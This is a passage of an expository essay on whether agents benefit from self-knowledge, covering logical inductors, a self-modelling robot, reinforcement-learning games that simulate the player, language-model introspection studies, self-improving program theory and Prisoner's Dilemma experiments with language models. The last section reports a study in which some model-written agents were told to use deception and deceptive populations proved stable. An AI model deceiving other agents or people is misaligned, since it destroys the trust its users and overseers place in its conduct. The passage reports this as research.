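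Logical inductors also trust their future beliefs. Even if a logical inductor now assigns a low probability to a sentence, its probability for that sentence is at least 95% on the assumption that it will later assign the sentence a probability above 95%. This has to allow for some imprecision about the future probability. For example, the inductor might ignore cases where that probability is below 95%, count cases above 95.1% in full, and give partial weight to those in between.

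The imprecision matters for a sentence such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the program assumes that its future probability will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the program gives it a very low probability. If the program assumes that its future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. So the program defers to its future beliefs when it knows them approximately, but not when it knows them exactly and they concern a paradox.

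An agent that reasons only by proof can't have the corresponding assurance that whatever it will prove is true. The logical inductor's trust is weaker than factivity, since a belief held with 95% confidence can be false. These guarantees also hold only in the long run, and they don't limit how long the program's beliefs about itself may take to become accurate.

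## What experiments with built agents show

To show that self-knowledge helps a built agent, an experiment has to compare two agents that differ only in what they know about themselves. But the better-informed agent usually differs in some other way too, such as how much it computes or what its instructions say.

An early example is a four-legged robot that the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for a simulated body that would have given the same readings. It then used the simulation to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings no longer fitted the model, so the robot revised the model and found a new gait. This is the simulation grade of the four grades of self-knowledge, except that the robot simulated its body rather than its program. A robot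 could also recover by trying gaits on its real body. The self-model replaces many of those trials with computation, so part of the advantage comes from extra computation.

### Games that simulate the player

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, which normally depend on what it has done. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study "extended environments", which can run a copy of the agent and also base rewards on what the copy does. Newcomb's problem is an extended environment because Omega simulates the player.

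In one game, a button appears on a random quarter of the turns. Pushing it earns 1 point and ignoring it costs 1 point. On the other turns, the agent's move makes no difference. Instead, the game shows a copy of the agent the same history with a button added at the end. The agent loses 1 point if the copy pushes the button and gains 1 if it doesn't.

An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. An agent that pushes half the time averages 0. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns, five times each:

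| Algorithm | Average points per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

All four agents did worse than one that pushes at random. They gained by pushing whenever they saw a button, and nothing they observed connected their losses on the other turns to what they would have done with a button. An agent that computed what it would do if there were a button could find the connection. But a one-line program that never pushes gets the full 0.5 without any information about itself.

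This fits the deflationary view. By the formal definition, a computable extended environment must treat two programs alike if they compute the same strategy, so a player's source code cannot matter. But the outcome can depend on what the player would do in situations it never reaches. Alexander and colleagues describe a game that gives an agent 1 point if it *would* choose *a* after choosing *b*. One agent always chooses *a*. Another also chooses *a*, but would repeat *b* if it had just chosen it. Neither ever chooses *b*, so they always play alike, but only the first agent gets the point.

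### An agent that checks whether its history is real

Another of their games rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. It keeps a copy of the agent that has seen the same observations and actions, but with every reward set to zero. On each turn:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The game asks the copy what it would do.
3. The agent gains 1 point if the two actions match, and otherwise loses 1.
4. The copy trains on the agent's action as if it had earned a reward of zero.

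This is nearly a paradox, because an agent that learns to ignore rewards in this game does so in response to rewards.

Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken every earlier action in its history. If so, it acts as usual, and if not, it repeats its first action forever. In real play the check always succeeds, so the agent never gets stuck repeating itself. But the copy has a false history, in which all the rewards were zero, and it soon finds an action there that it would not have taken. From then on the copy repeats its first action, so the game rewards one fixed action and punishes all others, a pattern that an ordinary learner can easily discover.

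To test this, they combined the game with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has two joysticks that control the cart equally well, but it loses points for using a different joystick from the one its copy would use. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 attempts, and repeated the experiment ten times. They also tried a version in which the copy sees the true rewards but learns half as fast as the agent. They report that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both games, but they show the gains only in graphs, without stating their size.

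In the reality check, the agent simulates itself by running its own decision rule on its past. In real play, the check never changes the agent's choice given the same history, so it helps only indirectly, by making the copy predictable. In the game about ignoring rewards, an agent that always used the same joystick would avoid every penalty without any self-knowledge. The experiment does not show that self-knowledge produced the gain, because it does not compare the reality check with another way of making the copy predictable, or with an agent that does the same amount of extra computation for another purpose.

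An agent could also receive the missing information directly. Alexander and Pedersen (2022), in *Pseudo-visibility*, imagine a guard in a computer game that can see a player but loses points during training for reacting to him. They add a note to each of the guard's observations, stating what the guard would do if the player were invisible. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment. They also prove that the guard would act exactly the same and earn the same rewards if the game supplied the note, so the guard doesn't have to work out the information about its own behaviour itself.

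### Whether language models predict themselves better than outsiders do

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Researchers have mostly tested whether these models can predict or describe their own behaviour, not whether they can read their own weights. An accurate prediction does not by itself show that a model has special access to itself, since an outsider might predict equally well from the same evidence.

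Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it predicted this behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on a record of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model used information about itself that the record did not contain.

Similarity could also explain the result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply to this kind of study. The reply found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond being most similar to itself. Someone might likewise predict their twin's choices well without any access to the twin's thoughts.

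A more recent experiment found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how a model would behave if its prompt were different. Each model trained on claims about itself and, separately, on the same kind of claims about the other model. Training greatly improved the models' judgements about themselves, but the other model did just as well when trained on the same claims. The improvement therefore seems to come from the training data.

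*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models know their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature was high or low. For comparison, the same model and other models judge the temperature from only the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. A sentence written at a high temperature often reads strangely, so a model can guess the setting from the text, as an outsider would.

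Some models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions models that learned to make risky decisions and could describe this tendency when asked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a stricter test, in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for different considerations, such as price. The models could report these weights in separate conversations, where they could not work them out from their earlier choices. Ordinary models could not guess the weights (their reports correlated with the true values at only 0.10 and −0.01). But the training may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could recall without observing how it decides.

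*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. These studies use prediction and general self-description to measure how accurate a model is about itself. They do not test whether this accuracy helps it do better at anything else.

### What a theory of self-improving programs proves

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system must be able to simulate itself if it is to keep improving itself without outside help. They connect this idea to the recursion theorem, and their theorems concern formally defined programs that contain a description of themselves:

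- Such a program can change any part of its code, including the part that makes the changes, and can turn itself into any other program in finitely many steps.
- A finite program that can make any specified change to itself must contain such a description, unless something outside supplies its code.
- No program can decide in general whether a change is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem.
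- If the program makes only changes that it has proved beneficial, it is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Their main claim is a conjecture, the "introspection threshold", that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with this kind of architecture. They offer no new data. Based on earlier experiments and the design of language models, they judge that current models have not been shown to reach the threshold. They say this does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

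The theorem that a program can turn into any other program shows little about improvement, because its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. In the last step, the program outputs the text of the desired program, which takes no self-knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also state the recursion theorem in Rogers's form, which, for an alteration meant to improve programs, gives a program whose behaviour the alteration leaves unchanged. They need Kleene's form, which gives a program that outputs an altered copy of itself. Ordinary programming languages satisfy both forms, so this is easy to fix.

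### Playing against a similar opponent

An agent that knows it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy may reason that the copy will make the same choice it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to such information. The researchers told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level.

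| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defects at 0%, and reaches full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity, in 70% of decisions, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, and cooperates slowly more often |

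When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker whose move it could not affect, as causal decision theory recommends. Other models took the similarity score *s* as the probability that the opponent would make the same move, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/2. (The threshold of 3/4 calculated earlier assumes that an opponent who does not make the same move makes the opposite one.)

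But some models also cooperated when the score carried no information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen did so when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as noise, and when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Several models therefore treat the mere mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate.

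Giving a model a score of 100% is not quite the same as telling it that it is playing against itself. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which agents were told whether their opponent would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the agents expected to share the opponent's reasoning, not on whether both were the same model.

Kundu and colleagues also had five models play each other using measured similarity scores. The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores came from how often the models agreed on moral questions, but 1.02 when they came from a difficult knowledge test on which the models often gave different answers. With the knowledge-test scores, the models almost always defected. The average rose to 1.62 when the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations on that test. They judged themselves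 much more alike than their answers were, which made them cooperate.

The experiment tests whether a model uses its own choice to predict its opponent's. It gives the models no access to their own text and does not ask them to simulate themselves. The similarity scores raised payoffs, but the results with meaningless scores show that such a gain does not require better self-knowledge.

### Language models that write programs for program games

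Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models understand programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Reasoning step by step before answering improved accuracy, in Mistral Small's case from 40% to 80% on the original programs. Extra computation can therefore produce a large gain without any extra information about the program.

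Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's source code and played ten rounds. The model then saw the result and the opponent's code and wrote a new program, continuing until it had written ten. They repeated this process ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agents. One kind aimed only to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception, and the third to use deception where it helped.

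The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. The model that wrote them kept responding to that code, and only 9.9% of its later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the model settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Such a program can sustain cooperation without reading any code because it needs only the opponent's past moves to choose its own.

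Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which kinds of agents would spread if those with higher payoffs became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

These experiments test knowledge of another program's code and the ability to predict what it will do. Their main comparisons vary the agents' goals, while every program can read its opponent's code. They do not separate the effect of reading code from that of remembering earlier moves, or measure what a program gains from access to its own code. A direct test would have the same model write programs for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some with access to their own code and some without, and keep everything else the same. The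 transparency experiments of Duclaux and colleagues come close to this design, but they vary only what programs know about their opponents.
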